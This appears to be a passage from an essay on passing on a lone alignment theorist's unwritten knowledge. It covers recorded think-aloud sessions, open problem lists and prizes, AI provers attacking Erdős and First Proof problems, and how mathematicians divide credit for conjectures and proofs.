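The following plan for an architect and one listener draws on the evidence above. Nobody seems to have tested it on research mathematicians.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The architect practises thinking aloud on a small problem |
| 5–30 | She works on the real question, aloud but without explaining |
| 30–45 | The listener asks about her choices |
| 45–55 | The listener explains the idea back, and she corrects him |
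| 55–60 | She says what he should have asked, and what they should cut |

The question for a live research session should be one that Kosoy has not answered but expects to make some progress on in 25 minutes. A past failure would also be suitable if she can retrace it. Her early attempts to find regret bounds for hypotheses with inequalities are a good candidate, since she mentions the obstacle only in a footnote to her thesis.

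The warm-up should resemble the real task. *Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training*, a randomised trial with golfers, found that participants thought the instructions were clearer when their training included examples from golf. For the next 25 minutes, the listener speaks only when the researcher falls silent, and says only "keep talking", because asking for her reasons would change what she does. He notes the time whenever she hesitates or changes direction.

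He can then ask what else she considered at those moments, what would have made her stop, and how long a similar step took her the first time. When he explains the idea back to her, he should include the parts he is unsure of. Petillo summarised Kosoy's agenda in this way, and her reply, "I wouldn't put it that way", led to a clearer account of how the agenda differs from the rest of the field.

Afterwards the listener turns his notes into a log, and the architect corrects it along with the transcript. Suppose, for instance, that she had spent the session on which whole numbers are sums of two squares, with zero allowed. The log might contain:

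| Time | What she tried | Why | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:10 | Listed the sums up to 20: 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 13, 16, 17, 18, 20 | To look for a pattern | Checked |
| 11:40 | Ruled out numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 | 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19 are missing, and a square leaves only 0 or 1 | Proved |
| 14:05 | Guessed that all other numbers work | It would be the simplest answer | False, because of 6 |
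| 16:30 | Looked only at primes | A product of two such sums is another one | Promising |
| 24:50 | Guessed that an odd prime works if it leaves a remainder of 1 | 5, 13 and 17 do | Not proved |

The final answer would probably omit the third row and might not include her reason for turning to primes in the fourth. The status column separates her guesses from her theorems, so nobody later mistakes the last row for an announced result.

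A newcomer can use the log as a set of exercises. She covers everything below the 14:05 entry, tries to repair the failed guess herself, and then compares her next step with the architect's. The architect could test whether the hour was useful by giving several students the same new problem, showing the recording to only half of them, and comparing how much help each half needs.

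## Open problem lists and prizes

An architect with no time for recorded sessions can still publish a list of open problems. A useful entry has five parts: an exact statement, the reason the problem matters, what people have already tried, what the author believes and how strongly, and what would count as a partial answer. Kosoy's 2025 project list had little more than names.

A better model is the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, which in 2023 offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions. The first arose from the negative variances described earlier, which can appear when an estimator tracks only some of the covariances. The untracked covariances are like gaps in a table that must be filled so that no combination of quantities has a negative variance. Suppose that three quantities each have a variance of 1, and that y₂ has a covariance of 0.9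 with both y₁ and y₃. The gap for y₁ and y₃ can then be filled with any value from 0.62 to 1, but not with 0.

In a larger table there may be no way to fill the gaps. ARC wanted an algorithm that decides whether the gaps can be filled, and that takes roughly n × m steps for a table with n rows, n columns and m known entries. If n is 1,000 and m is 10,000, that is ten million steps, whereas the usual methods take around a billion just to check a complete table.

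ARC would also accept a proof that the task is too hard, and it promised smaller prizes for partial progress or for anything that helped it realise it should give up. It explained the motivation only briefly and referred readers to an appendix of the 2022 paper. The announcement did not mention the known running times, and its author apologised for this in the comments. Readers also found a flaw in the problem statement. ARC had thought it made no difference whether the variances were known, but a quantity with zero variance cannot have a covariance of 1 with anything, however the gaps are filled. ARC then changed the question to assume that all the variances are known.

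Months after the announcement, the author wrote in a comment that he now "pretty strongly" suspected that the first problem had no solution in its original form, and advised people not to start working on it. Anyone who read only the announcement would have missed this warning.

### A vague direction rewritten

Many directions in alignment agendas are much less exact. ALTER offered a prize for work on Kosoy's agenda, and the last of its eight topics was "a theory of reinforcement learning with traps", where traps are irreversible changes. One suggestion was to start from a safe baseline policy.

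*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains the difficulty with two possible worlds. In one, action A leads to a high reward for ever and action B to a low one, and in the other it is the reverse. Whatever the agent does, there is a world in which it has at least an even chance of losing the high reward for good, so no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret in both. Here is one way to turn the topic into an entry:

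| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | An agent faces one of K known environments, each with finitely many states, which it can see. It does not know which environment is real. A trap is a state from which it cannot return to the start. It has a baseline policy that avoids traps in all K environments. Call a strategy δ-safe if, in each environment, it has at most a probability δ of ever entering a trap. Is there a δ-safe strategy whose long-run average reward in each environment is at least that of any other δ-safe strategy, minus an error that shrinks to zero with δ? |
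| Why it matters | Regret bounds usually assume that every action is reversible, but in the real world an agent can fall off a cliff. |
| What is known | The error cannot be zero. Suppose A and B are both traps in world 1, only A is safe and pays well in world 2, and only B does in world 3. A strategy can spend its whole permitted risk on trying A or on trying B, but not on both. |
| Belief | For Kosoy to fill in, as a probability with a reason |
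| Partial answers | A proof for K = 2 or for environments without randomness; a strategy that works but takes too long to compute; a counterexample |

An outsider can draft four of the entry's five parts. Kosoy has written that traps reveal a fault in how guarantees are usually defined, not in the agents. This suggests that she expects some version of the question to have a good answer, but it is not an estimate for this particular version. The question may be easy with a finite list of environments, and she might object that the interesting case has infinitely many. She could probably say so within a minute, which would make the entry much more useful to a student.

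### How lists last and decay

The best-known list of this kind is the Scottish Book. Stefan Banach and other mathematicians in Lwów, then in Poland, met in the Scottish Café and from 1935 wrote problems in a notebook there. They added remarks and solutions, and sometimes offered prizes such as a bottle of wine. In 1936 Stanisław Mazur offered a live goose for a problem in functional analysis. Per Enflo solved it in 1972, and Mazur gave him the goose. The prize showed which problem Mazur cared about, though it was too small to motivate years of work.

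The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems and offered money for some of them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain that the amount reflected how important or difficult he thought a problem was. He offered $500 for a question about sums of whole numbers and $5,000 for one about evenly spaced whole numbers. The amounts therefore preserve part of his judgement, which is the kind of knowledge that is hardest to write down.

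Erdős's problems were scattered over decades of papers until Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site had 1,217 problems in September 2026, of which 652 were unsolved. Even this careful list was partly out of date. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model had found solutions already in the literature to problems that the website listed as "open", which meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

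Open problem lists go out of date faster when nobody maintains them. In a 2026 comment on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a reader recalled that MIRI had once tried to divide alignment into small problems that mathematicians would enjoy. MIRI later mostly gave up on that agenda, and the reader no longer knew which problems were still open or seemed to matter. He named five researchers who might know, including Demski, Garrabrant and Wentworth.

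The replies did not produce a list. One person, who had been away from the field for a couple of years, doubted that it was feasible to point people at the parts that matter. Another thought many of the problems were either ill-defined or too hard. For example, a theory of "counterlogicals" has to describe what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. No such situation exists, so someone must first decide on philosophical grounds what properties the theory should have. The same person mentioned tiling agents as an example of how hard it is to prove things about programs. Soares had reported in 2018 that he had solved the original version of that problem, but nobody in the discussion mentioned this.

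The reader also asked whether MIRI's strategy had ever drawn in anyone who then did useful work, and got no direct answer. Instead, a mathematician announced a public collection with more than 100 pages of open problems that Claude and GPT had generated while he was writing a survey. The collection may help newcomers, but an AI model can't report what MIRI's researchers tried and abandoned if they never wrote it down. Somebody will also need to keep such a long list current.

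Keeping a prize announcement current can be simple. ARC's contest for the matrix problems had closed, but its announcement still described the bounty as active when a reader posted an attempt. He had spent only a couple of hours on it, but someone else might spend a month.

### Prizes for alignment theory

ALTER offered a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda. It was open for more than a year, until 1 October 2023. Entrants had to contribute a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or an unexpected definition with many natural properties. Examples of work that would have qualified included the definition of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis and the central definition of infra-Bayesian physicalism. Four judges would each give a finalist up to 4 points, and a winner would need at least 12 out of 16.

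The prize drew one submission, which was not good enough. ALTER had mainly wanted to find people to hire who could work with little guidance, so the prize failed at that too.

The Alignment Research Center's matrix completion prize attracted several useful submissions but no complete solution. According to the center's *Matrix completion prize results*, three entries received $500 each. Elad Hazan solved a related problem and pointed out a relevant paper, Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos analysed the difficulty in a comment, and Shalev Ben-David showed how to reduce the problem to a known calculation.

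The main difficulty was precision. ARC wanted a running time that grew with the logarithm of the precision, so that reducing the error from a thousandth to a millionth would only double the running time. With the most obvious methods, the running time grows as a power of the precision, and the same improvement could take 1,000 times as long. After the contest closed, Angell (2024) claimed solutions of this slower type in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*.

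ARC spent $1,500 on prizes and learned that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution. It also stopped requiring that an estimator never give any combination of quantities a negative variance. It now seemed more realistic to require only that the estimated variance of a particular combination not be negative once somebody supplies a proof for that combination. A theorem by Eric Neyman also supported this change, so the contest was not the only reason for it. Nobody won the contest, but ARC could still benefit from it because it had said it would pay for reasons to give up.

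In the 2022 discussion under Abram Demski's *[Closed] Job Offering*, one reader suggested a bounty for explaining infra-Bayesianism, since bounties had seemed to work for ARC's problem of how to get an AI system to report what it knows. Another replied that bounties are better for "bitesize contributions", such as a variety of proposals. He said he would not take on a long and difficult project for a chance of a prize, especially if the winner depended on subjective judgement. He proposed bounties for pieces that take a couple of weeks, and jobs for the people who do them well.

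Someone who would need six months to produce a theorem, and thinks it has a one-in-five chance of winning $50,000, can expect $10,000 on average but will probably get nothing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) required only a proposal for its contest on reporting what a system knows. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The contests also differed in how many people understood the subject, so this comparison does not prove that the size of the task made the difference.

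One counterexample is a prize for alignment research in general that Mowshowitz and Slepnev ran in 2018. They gave $7,500 to Kosoy for the first exposition of her agenda, which they found much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject. But Kosoy already understood the agenda and wanted other people to read about it, whereas an outsider would have had to spend months learning it first.

ARC's 2026 contest combines the two approaches. AIcrowd runs the contest and automatically scores entries by how well they estimate the output of random neural networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) put the total prize pool at more than $150,000. Besides the prizes for high scores, two prizes worth $30,000 together are for the methods that most improve ARC's understanding. Entrants for these two prizes must submit an explanation of their method, in which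 negative results are welcome. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) encourage entrants to use AI but ask them to label any explanation they have not checked as guesswork. Submissions for the last phase closed on 17 October.

### AI systems as solvers

By 2026 AI systems could attempt many listed problems at little cost, including some from mathematicians' private notes. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, a paper with ten questions from their own research. They had unpublished proofs for all ten and posted the answers online in encrypted form. For a week anyone could try the questions, with or without AI, and then the mathematicians released their solutions. They set no rules and graded nothing, so the first round has no official score.

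For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers tested four systems themselves. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams had built the other three on publicly available models. Thirty referees graded 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written which proof. They also considered the writing and citations, and could ask for revisions as a journal would. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade.

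These problems are probably fairly representative of the lemmas in a theorist's notes, because each had arisen in somebody's research and had a fairly short proof. However, the contributors work in established fields, and a system that attempts one of Kosoy's lemmas has far fewer related papers to draw on.

Erdős's problems are a harder test because nobody knows the answers. *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported success rates of only one or two per cent, with most successes on the easier problems. In May, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 statements it attempted. Terence Tao complained that companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody could tell how often the systems succeed.

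Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore asked Bloom to choose problems in advance. He picked 68 he considered especially interesting and difficult, each worth a paper in a leading journal. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. When Epoch AI published the results on 1 September, GPT-6 Astra had solved two and four other models none. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000. Astra solved three more in further attempts, some with larger budgets, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

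One of the five was the $500 question, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of 2 are an example, but other sets of the same size can have a smaller largest number. The largest number in {1, 2, 4, 8} is 8, while in {3, 5, 6, 7} it is 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some sets have a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. One of its two successful attempts cost $405.

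Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) recorded on 29 October that 17 of the 68 problems now had solutions, many of them from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. OpenAI did not have to work within Epoch AI's budget, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### What a prover can do with private conjectures

A prover can be very useful for an exact conjecture or an announced result without a written proof. The clearest report from an alignment theorist is Lorell's account of the natural latents theorem, which AI models proved in Lean after a $500 bounty had produced no proof. But a proof takes far more work to formalise when it needs results that nobody has formalised yet. A model's proof about the unit distance conjecture, another of Erdős's problems, took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because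 it relied on one deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library. A theorist with unusual definitions may do better to ask for an ordinary proof first and formalise only the steps she doubts.

A prover can also detect a definition that has changed without notice. Given the theorem about sums of two squares with the old definition, it should quickly return a counterexample, though it cannot determine which definition the theorist now uses.

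Dead ends are a more mixed case, because a prover can confirm a counterexample but a failed search proves little. Astra solved the $500 problem in only two of Epoch AI's four attempts. Still, the AlphaProof Nexus researchers wrote that failed attempts improved their collaborators' understanding of a problem, as The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress* reports. An entry in a problem list should therefore now record which model tried the problem, when, and with what budget, as Epoch AI does for its own solutions. However, if an architect spent four months on work that led nowhere, the prover will have no information about it unless she provides it.

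Provers are least able to replace a theorist's judgement about what to ask. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that after OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August, people found that two other models could reproduce one of them in an ordinary chat. Those models could apparently have proved it already, but nobody had asked the right question. If this is common, a theorist's private list of promising conjectures is worth more than it was when each proof took a year.

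Easy machine proofs also weaken one of the architect's reasons for publishing her list. She used to need other people to work on her conjectures, but may now prefer to run a prover on them privately. Somebody still has to explain the results, though. Bloom has written informal accounts of Astra's five solutions, and understood the one about distinct sums better after reinterpreting it in terms of lattices. He describes these accounts as placeholders until experts write proper papers. An architect who collects machine proofs without explaining them will have more theorems, but outsiders will understand even less of what she knows.

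## Credit when others prove a theorist's conjecture

An architect who publishes her conjectures hopes that somebody will prove them, and if somebody does, she has to share the credit. People can earn credit by posing the question, finding the right definition, believing the right answer, sketching a proof, completing it or explaining it. Different people did nearly all of these things in the history of the theorem on sums of two squares, which was the last guess in the sample session log. The theorem is that an odd prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4.

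| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Posing the question | Diophantus, whose problems led later readers to ask which numbers are sums of two squares |
| Believing the right answer | Albert Girard, who stated it in 1625 |
| Sketching the proof | Pierre de Fermat, who claimed a proof in 1640 and later named his method but gave few details |
| Completing the proof | Leonhard Euler, in 1749 |
| Finding the definition | Carl Friedrich Gauss, who introduced the numbers a + bi with whole a and b |
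| Explaining it | Richard Dedekind, who used Gauss's numbers to give shorter proofs |

Mathematicians usually name the theorem on sums of two squares after Fermat, although Girard had stated it earlier and Euler published the first proof. Famous people often get more than their share of the credit. *who gets listed first on a collaborative article or book* (2025), a blog post, makes the same point about Pontryagin's maximum principle, a basic result of control theory, by asking whether readers have heard of Pontryagin's three co-authors.

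Believing the right answer can take some persistence, though it may look like the smallest contribution. Bernard Malgrange, who proved an important theorem about smooth functions in the 1960s, wrote that René Thom had proposed it to him as a conjecture and had to make "a great effort to overcome my initial scepticism". Without Thom, Malgrange might never have tried to prove it.

### Jaffe and Quinn's argument

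Jaffe and Quinn made the best-known argument about credit for unproved mathematics in *Theoretical mathematics*, the 1993 article that provoked Thurston's essay. They start from the premise that papers in good mathematics journals are nearly always sound, so a mathematician can use a published theorem without checking it. Even a small number of serious errors would force everybody to spend much more time checking.

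They add the premise that mathematicians do not give credit twice for the same result. If X announces a theorem with a rough outline of a proof, and people accept it as X's theorem, someone who then spends two years working out the proof gets credit only for filling in the details. Had X called the statement a conjecture, that person would have gotten credit for proving it.

Jaffe and Quinn conclude that able people will avoid filling the gaps in the result. Others cannot safely build on it, because they do not know which parts are reliable. Jaffe and Quinn call the outcome a "dead area". Somebody usually fills the gaps eventually, often much later and with methods from another topic where credit was still available.

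Their remedy is mostly labelling. An author without a complete proof should write "conjecture" rather than "theorem" and "predict" rather than "show", and should agree to leave a major share of the credit to whoever proves the result. Journals should publish a research announcement only if it summarises a full paper that a journal has already accepted.

Jaffe had experienced the problem himself. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a proof that phase transitions occur in quantum field theory, which Jaffe and two colleagues were trying to prove. Two years later no proof had appeared, so Jaffe's group resumed work and found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement a couple of years after that. The announcement had apparently delayed Jaffe's group by about two years, but the group still got the credit, so the case is better evidence that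 announcements cause delay than that they leave no credit for the people who finish the work.

Another of their examples counts against the premise that nobody gets credit twice. In 1954 Andrey Kolmogorov announced that certain regular motions, like those of planets in an idealised solar system, survive a small disturbance. Most people found his outline too thin to reconstruct a proof from. Vladimir Arnold proved one version in 1959 and Jürgen Moser another in 1962. Mathematicians now call the subject KAM theory, after all three.

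### What the critics said

The *Bulletin* of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), which had published Jaffe and Quinn's article, printed fifteen replies alongside Thurston's essay. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Michael Atiyah agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but thought Jaffe and Quinn gave too much credit to whoever completes a proof. They had praised Pierre Deligne and Alexander Grothendieck for proving the Weil conjectures, and Atiyah replied that André Weil deserved considerable credit for the whole conception. He also mentioned William Hodge, whose proof of his main theorem was faulty because he did not know enough analysis. Better analysts repaired the proof, but Hodge kept the credit because mathematicians judged his idea more important than the repair.

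The physicist Daniel Friedan questioned whether there was a problem. In his view, a rigorous proof already earns substantial credit if it is very difficult, contains new ideas, or shows that the theorist was wrong. Routine proofs earn little, and he asked whether they should earn more. In a one-person agenda they should, because if only the architect can tell which parts of a theory are true, a routine proof is valuable to everyone who wants to use the theory, however few new ideas the proof contains.

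Albert Schwarz, a mathematical physicist, objected to any fixed division of credit because in some fields the rigorous proof is a hundred times harder than the heuristic argument, while in others the last step needs only careful work by a student. He also found the single label "conjecture" too crude. In 1987 he conjectured that quantum field theory could explain the Jones polynomial, a way of telling knots apart. A year later Edward Witten gave a heuristic proof and went much further. Under Jaffe and Quinn's rule, both statements would count as conjectures, although Schwarz considered his contribution negligible beside Witten's.

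Schwarz therefore proposed a set of standard notices. One that would suit many architects says that the author has detailed proofs, does not plan to write them up, and will help anybody who wants to. A student who read this notice beside an announced result would know that the work was available and that the author would welcome it, but not whether she would get any credit.

The historian Jeremy Gray pointed out that labels do not help when an author is sincerely mistaken. An author who believes he has a proof will call his claim a theorem, and a referee who shares his intuition may agree. Wentworth and Lorell's false theorem about resampling was one such case. Gray also worried that a respectable category for unproved work would let good mathematicians stop trying to prove their claims, even though they are often the people most likely to succeed.

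Benoit Mandelbrot, known for his work on fractals, wrote the angriest reply and accused Jaffe and Quinn of wanting a police state. Yet his own experience supports their advice. When he found something that might interest mathematicians, he deliberately presented it to them as a conjecture. Others promptly took up the challenge and proved theorems, and he agreed that they deserved full credit for them.

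Thurston partly explained the decline of foliations by saying that people avoid a field in which they cannot earn credit. But he disagreed with the assumption that credit should go mainly to people who prove theorems. He compared mathematicians to a football team, in which one or two players score but nobody thinks the others wasted their efforts. A group of mathematicians can often see which theorems are coming without knowing who will prove them. Whoever proves one gains confidence and a more central place in the field, and usually becomes more productive as a result. Thurston thought that many more people would benefit in this way if mathematicians also rewarded explanation and new ways of thinking. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that he was defending his own work.

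In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed with Thurston that theorists are part of a team, and concluded that theorists must share the credit. They did not accept his view that written documents are secondary. Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed before anybody had checked the details. In December 1993 Jaffe and Quinn noted that the details were still inconclusive. The proof did have a gap, which Wiles repaired the following year with help from his former student Richard Taylor. Wiles and Taylor published the supporting argument as a joint paper, which gave Taylor visible credit for his help.

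Jaffe and Quinn also wanted to protect readers who are far from the main centres or reading decades later. Leading mathematicians can judge a speculative paper for themselves, but these readers have to rely on the text. Nearly every reader of a one-person agenda is in the same position, so the argument for labels is stronger there than in the fields Jaffe and Quinn discussed. Their rule for announcements is harder to apply, because they objected only to publishing announcements in journals, not to circulating them informally. A forum post is informal, but in AI alignment it may be the only publication a result ever gets.

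### Gabber, the quasithin groups and Perelman

The mathematician Ofer Gabber has proved many theorems in algebraic geometry without writing them up. Other people have written them up for him and put his name in the title. Gabber proved Grothendieck's absolute purity conjecture, and in 2002 Kazuhiro Fujiwara published the proof in an article whose title ends "after Gabber". Members of a seminar at the École polytechnique later worked through another group of Gabber's results and published them in 2014 as a large volume whose title begins *Travaux de Gabber* ("Works of Gabber").

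This arrangement separates credit for a theorem from credit for writing it up, so Gabber is credited with the proof and Fujiwara with the article. It works well for an established mathematician such as Luc Illusie, one of the volume's editors, who had little need of another theorem. But a hiring committee might count a student's two years of work on such a volume as service to Gabber.

The finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. In the early 1980s Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated the work of classifying them, announced that the classification was complete. It still had a gap, because one difficult case, the quasithin groups, depended on a manuscript of about 800 pages that Geoffrey Mason had not finished and never published.

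Jaffe and Quinn listed the classification among their success stories. Two replies to them mentioned the gap. Saunders Mac Lane wrote that a small part was not yet published, and Morris Hirsch had heard that some of the assigned parts were never completed. "Who's in charge here, anyway?" he asked. In 2004 Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of the missing case that filled two volumes and more than 1,200 pages.

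The delay of about twenty years fits Jaffe and Quinn's argument. Gorenstein had announced the theorem, so anyone who finished the quasithin case would be completing something that most mathematicians thought was already done. Aschbacher could take it on without needing the credit because he had already proved other major parts of the classification and established his reputation. But lack of credit probably doesn't fully explain the delay, since very few people had the expertise and many did not know that anything was missing. Mason's years of work earned him little credit for the theorem because nobody could cite an unfinished manuscript as a proof.

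The dispute over Grigori Perelman's work on the geometrization conjecture was about whether anything remained to be proved. His three papers were very concise and relied on Ricci flow, a method that Richard Hamilton had developed to tackle the conjecture by gradually smoothing a space. Three pairs of mathematicians then wrote out the argument in detail. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott called their text *Notes on Perelman's Papers*, claiming no credit for the theorem. In 2006 Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published theirs as *A Complete Proof of the Poincaré and Geometrization Conjectures*, and many mathematicians took the title to mean that Perelman's proof had been incomplete.

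Cao and Zhu later changed their paper's title to *Hamilton–Perelman's Proof* of the two conjectures. They acknowledged that one of their arguments came from Kleiner and Lott's notes, and apologised for the oversight. The usual view today is that Perelman proved the theorem and the others verified and explained it. Perelman wanted Hamilton to get more of the credit, and when he turned down a million-dollar prize in 2010, he said that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own.

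Jaffe and Quinn's rule would have given the later authors a major share of the credit for the theorem if Perelman's papers were a sketch, but would have treated their work as exposition if the papers were a proof. Experts could settle which it was because several groups understood the argument well enough to say how much was missing. In a one-person agenda, the architect may be the only person able to judge this, and her own credit depends on the answer.

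### Authorship in the learning-theoretic agenda

The published work shows two ways in which Kosoy's junior collaborators have received credit. MATS scholars wrote *Infra-Bayesian Logic* without her as a coauthor, but they say in the text that she introduced the idea and thank her "for providing ideas and reading drafts". Appel is the first author of the 2025 paper on regret bounds that he wrote with her.

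The scholars' arrangement resembles the usual one between a mathematics student and a supervisor. The American Mathematical Society's statement on directing doctoral theses, *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics*, describes supervision as laborious work that need not advance the supervisor's own research, even though the supervisor provides the student's problems. In the laboratory sciences, by contrast, the head of a group often expects to be an author. A student who joins Kosoy's agenda can see from the acknowledgement that Kosoy may supply an idea without becoming an author of the paper.

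The acknowledgement has disadvantages for the student too. An employer who reads that the idea was Kosoy's may see the paper as just a well-executed exercise. The project also did not reach its main goal, and only the scholars are listed as its authors, so a reader who doesn't know the subject might blame them for a difficulty that was already in the idea.

Appel's case shows that a collaborator can move from writing up Kosoy's theorems to leading a paper. In 2020 Appel and Kosoy, signing as Diffractor and Vanessa, credited her with nearly all the ideas and him with the write-up, but called the sequence a true joint effort that would not exist without both of them. Five years later he was first author of the paper with the theory's most general learning theorem. One career is limited evidence of what a student can expect, especially since Appel had already worked on the theory for longer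 than any MATS placement lasts.

The 2020 statement is more informative than a list of names, but it probably understates Appel's contribution. The phrase "typed everything up" sounds like clerical work, but the write-up exposed the problems in Kosoy's earlier posts. A better statement would also have listed the problems he found. People who write up somebody else's ideas tend to forget such contributions, because the problems don't appear in the finished text.

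Readers could have inferred little from the order of the names alone on the 2025 paper, because Appel comes before Kosoy in the alphabet. They removed the ambiguity by stating that Appel was first author. In machine learning, readers usually assume that the first author did most of the work, but mathematicians generally do not.

### The professional rules

Mathematicians traditionally list authors alphabetically because they think that ideas in joint work grow out of discussion and cannot be divided among the participants. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015), almost 60% of joint papers in 2009–2013 had their authors in alphabetical order. This figure includes coincidences, since two names in random order are alphabetical half the time. If every joint paper had two authors and the papers that ignored the tradition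 put them in random order, a figure of 60% would mean that only 20% followed it deliberately:

20% + ½ × 80% = 60%

The true share is higher, because many papers have three or more authors, whose names rarely fall into alphabetical order by chance. But a reader who sees two names in alphabetical order often can't tell what the order means. The AMS concedes that scholars from other fields misunderstand the custom, which sometimes harms young mathematicians. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein avoids the problem by publishing his rules. He explains in *Authorship policies* that author order in the mathematical tradition doesn't indicate who led the work.

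The American Mathematical Society's *Ethical Guidelines* (2005), last amended in 2022, state that mathematicians should credit even unpublished material and announced results, because knowing that something is true is valuable, however one learns it. They also state that anyone who announces a result should publish full details "without unreasonable delay", since a premature claim holds back others working towards the same goal. This is close to Jaffe and Quinn's argument, but the AMS does not ask authors to call the result a conjecture.

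The AMS guidelines do not define an unreasonable delay, and the AMS says it cannot enforce them. Kosoy took about two years to publish the proof of the bandit theorem she had announced in a footnote. Mac Lane mentioned a long 1988 article that completed proofs of results its authors had been announcing since 1980, and commented "Better Late than Never". Kosoy's delay was much shorter than those eight years, which is longer than most students can wait.

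The AMS requires that every author has made a significant contribution to the content, and that everyone who has made one is offered authorship. Posing a good conjecture or supplying the idea for a logic might count as significant. The scholars may have offered Kosoy authorship, and she may have declined. The published acknowledgement does not show whether this happened, and the rule does not require the scholars to disclose it.

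None of these rules addresses proofs written by a machine. The guidelines define plagiarism as knowingly presenting another *person's* discovery as one's own. The National Science Foundation's definition, which the American Mathematical Society's *Authorial Integrity Policy* quotes, also concerns another person's ideas, results or words. Read literally, neither definition covers someone who takes a proof from an AI model and claims to have found it, although doing so would plainly be dishonest. Publishers have started to fill the gap. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. It also said that people who use one must disclose how, and are responsible for everything in the paper.

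Such a policy doesn't settle which of the eligible people should be authors. Suppose a stranger copies one of Kosoy's conjectures into a prover and has a Lean proof the next morning. He has contributed very little, and the model cannot take the credit. Most of the human work was in the conjecture and its definitions, so Kosoy has a stronger claim to credit than if the stranger had found the proof himself. Whoever then works out why the proof succeeds also has a good claim, and a better one than whoever paid for the computing time.

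### A conjecture proved twice

A harder case involves no machine. An architect publishes a conjecture, then proves it in her notes and tells nobody. A year later, a student who has never seen the notes proves it unaided and sends her the manuscript.

One option is for the student to publish alone and not mention the architect's private proof. He found the argument and wrote it down without plagiarising anyone. She had not announced her proof, so he could not have credited her for it. If she could claim a share afterwards, nobody could safely work on any of her conjectures, because she might already have proved them. Her proof may also be wrong, since nobody else has checked it.

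The student could also publish alone but add a sentence saying that the architect had an earlier unpublished proof. The AMS wants attribution to record when and how ideas arose, and it asks for credit for unpublished work. Readers would have more reason to trust the theorem too, since two people who reach the same result independently are less likely both to be wrong. Some readers will think less of the student's theorem because the architect had already proved it, but he can limit the damage by stating that he did not know about her proof.

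They might instead write a joint paper. The AMS says this may be desirable when independent researchers find they have produced identical results. It is fairest to the architect, who did the same work first. If her proof is more general or uses a different method, the joint paper will also be better than the student's alone. But readers may assume that the well-known author had the ideas and the student did the writing. The student may also find it hard to refuse a joint paper, especially if he needs a reference from the architect.

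Lastly, she could write up her own proof and publish it separately. Each of them would then get credit for exactly what they wrote, and others could compare the two arguments. It would also get her private notes into print. But if she has put off writing for a year, she may put it off again, and he should not have to wait for her.

The second option usually seems best. It gives the student credit for the theorem, because he made it available to others, and it keeps the history accurate. A joint paper is better if the architect's proof adds something readers would want and the student prefers a joint paper when he is truly free to refuse. If she had announced the result, he would have to cite the announcement, but her claim to a share of the paper would hardly be stronger, because by the AMS's standard she would have failed to publish the details in time.

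The word "unaided" should also be used carefully. The architect may have suggested the problem to the student because she knew it had a solution. If she told him the conjecture was certainly true, she saved him from searching for counterexamples, and perhaps from giving up. He should thank her for this even if she never showed him any of her proof.

### An agreement made beforehand

The architect and the student could avoid most of this by agreeing on terms before he starts. She would first tell him whether each problem he might choose is proved in her notes, sketched, believed or open. If she would rather not reveal a proof, she can encrypt it and post the file with a date, as First Proof did with its answers. When he finishes, she decrypts the file so that both can see what she had and whether it was complete.

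They could then settle authorship for the likely outcomes:

| Outcome | Authors | What the paper states |
|---|---|---|
| He proves a conjecture that she had not proved | The student | The conjecture is hers |
| He completes a proof that she sketched for him | Both | Who supplied which steps |
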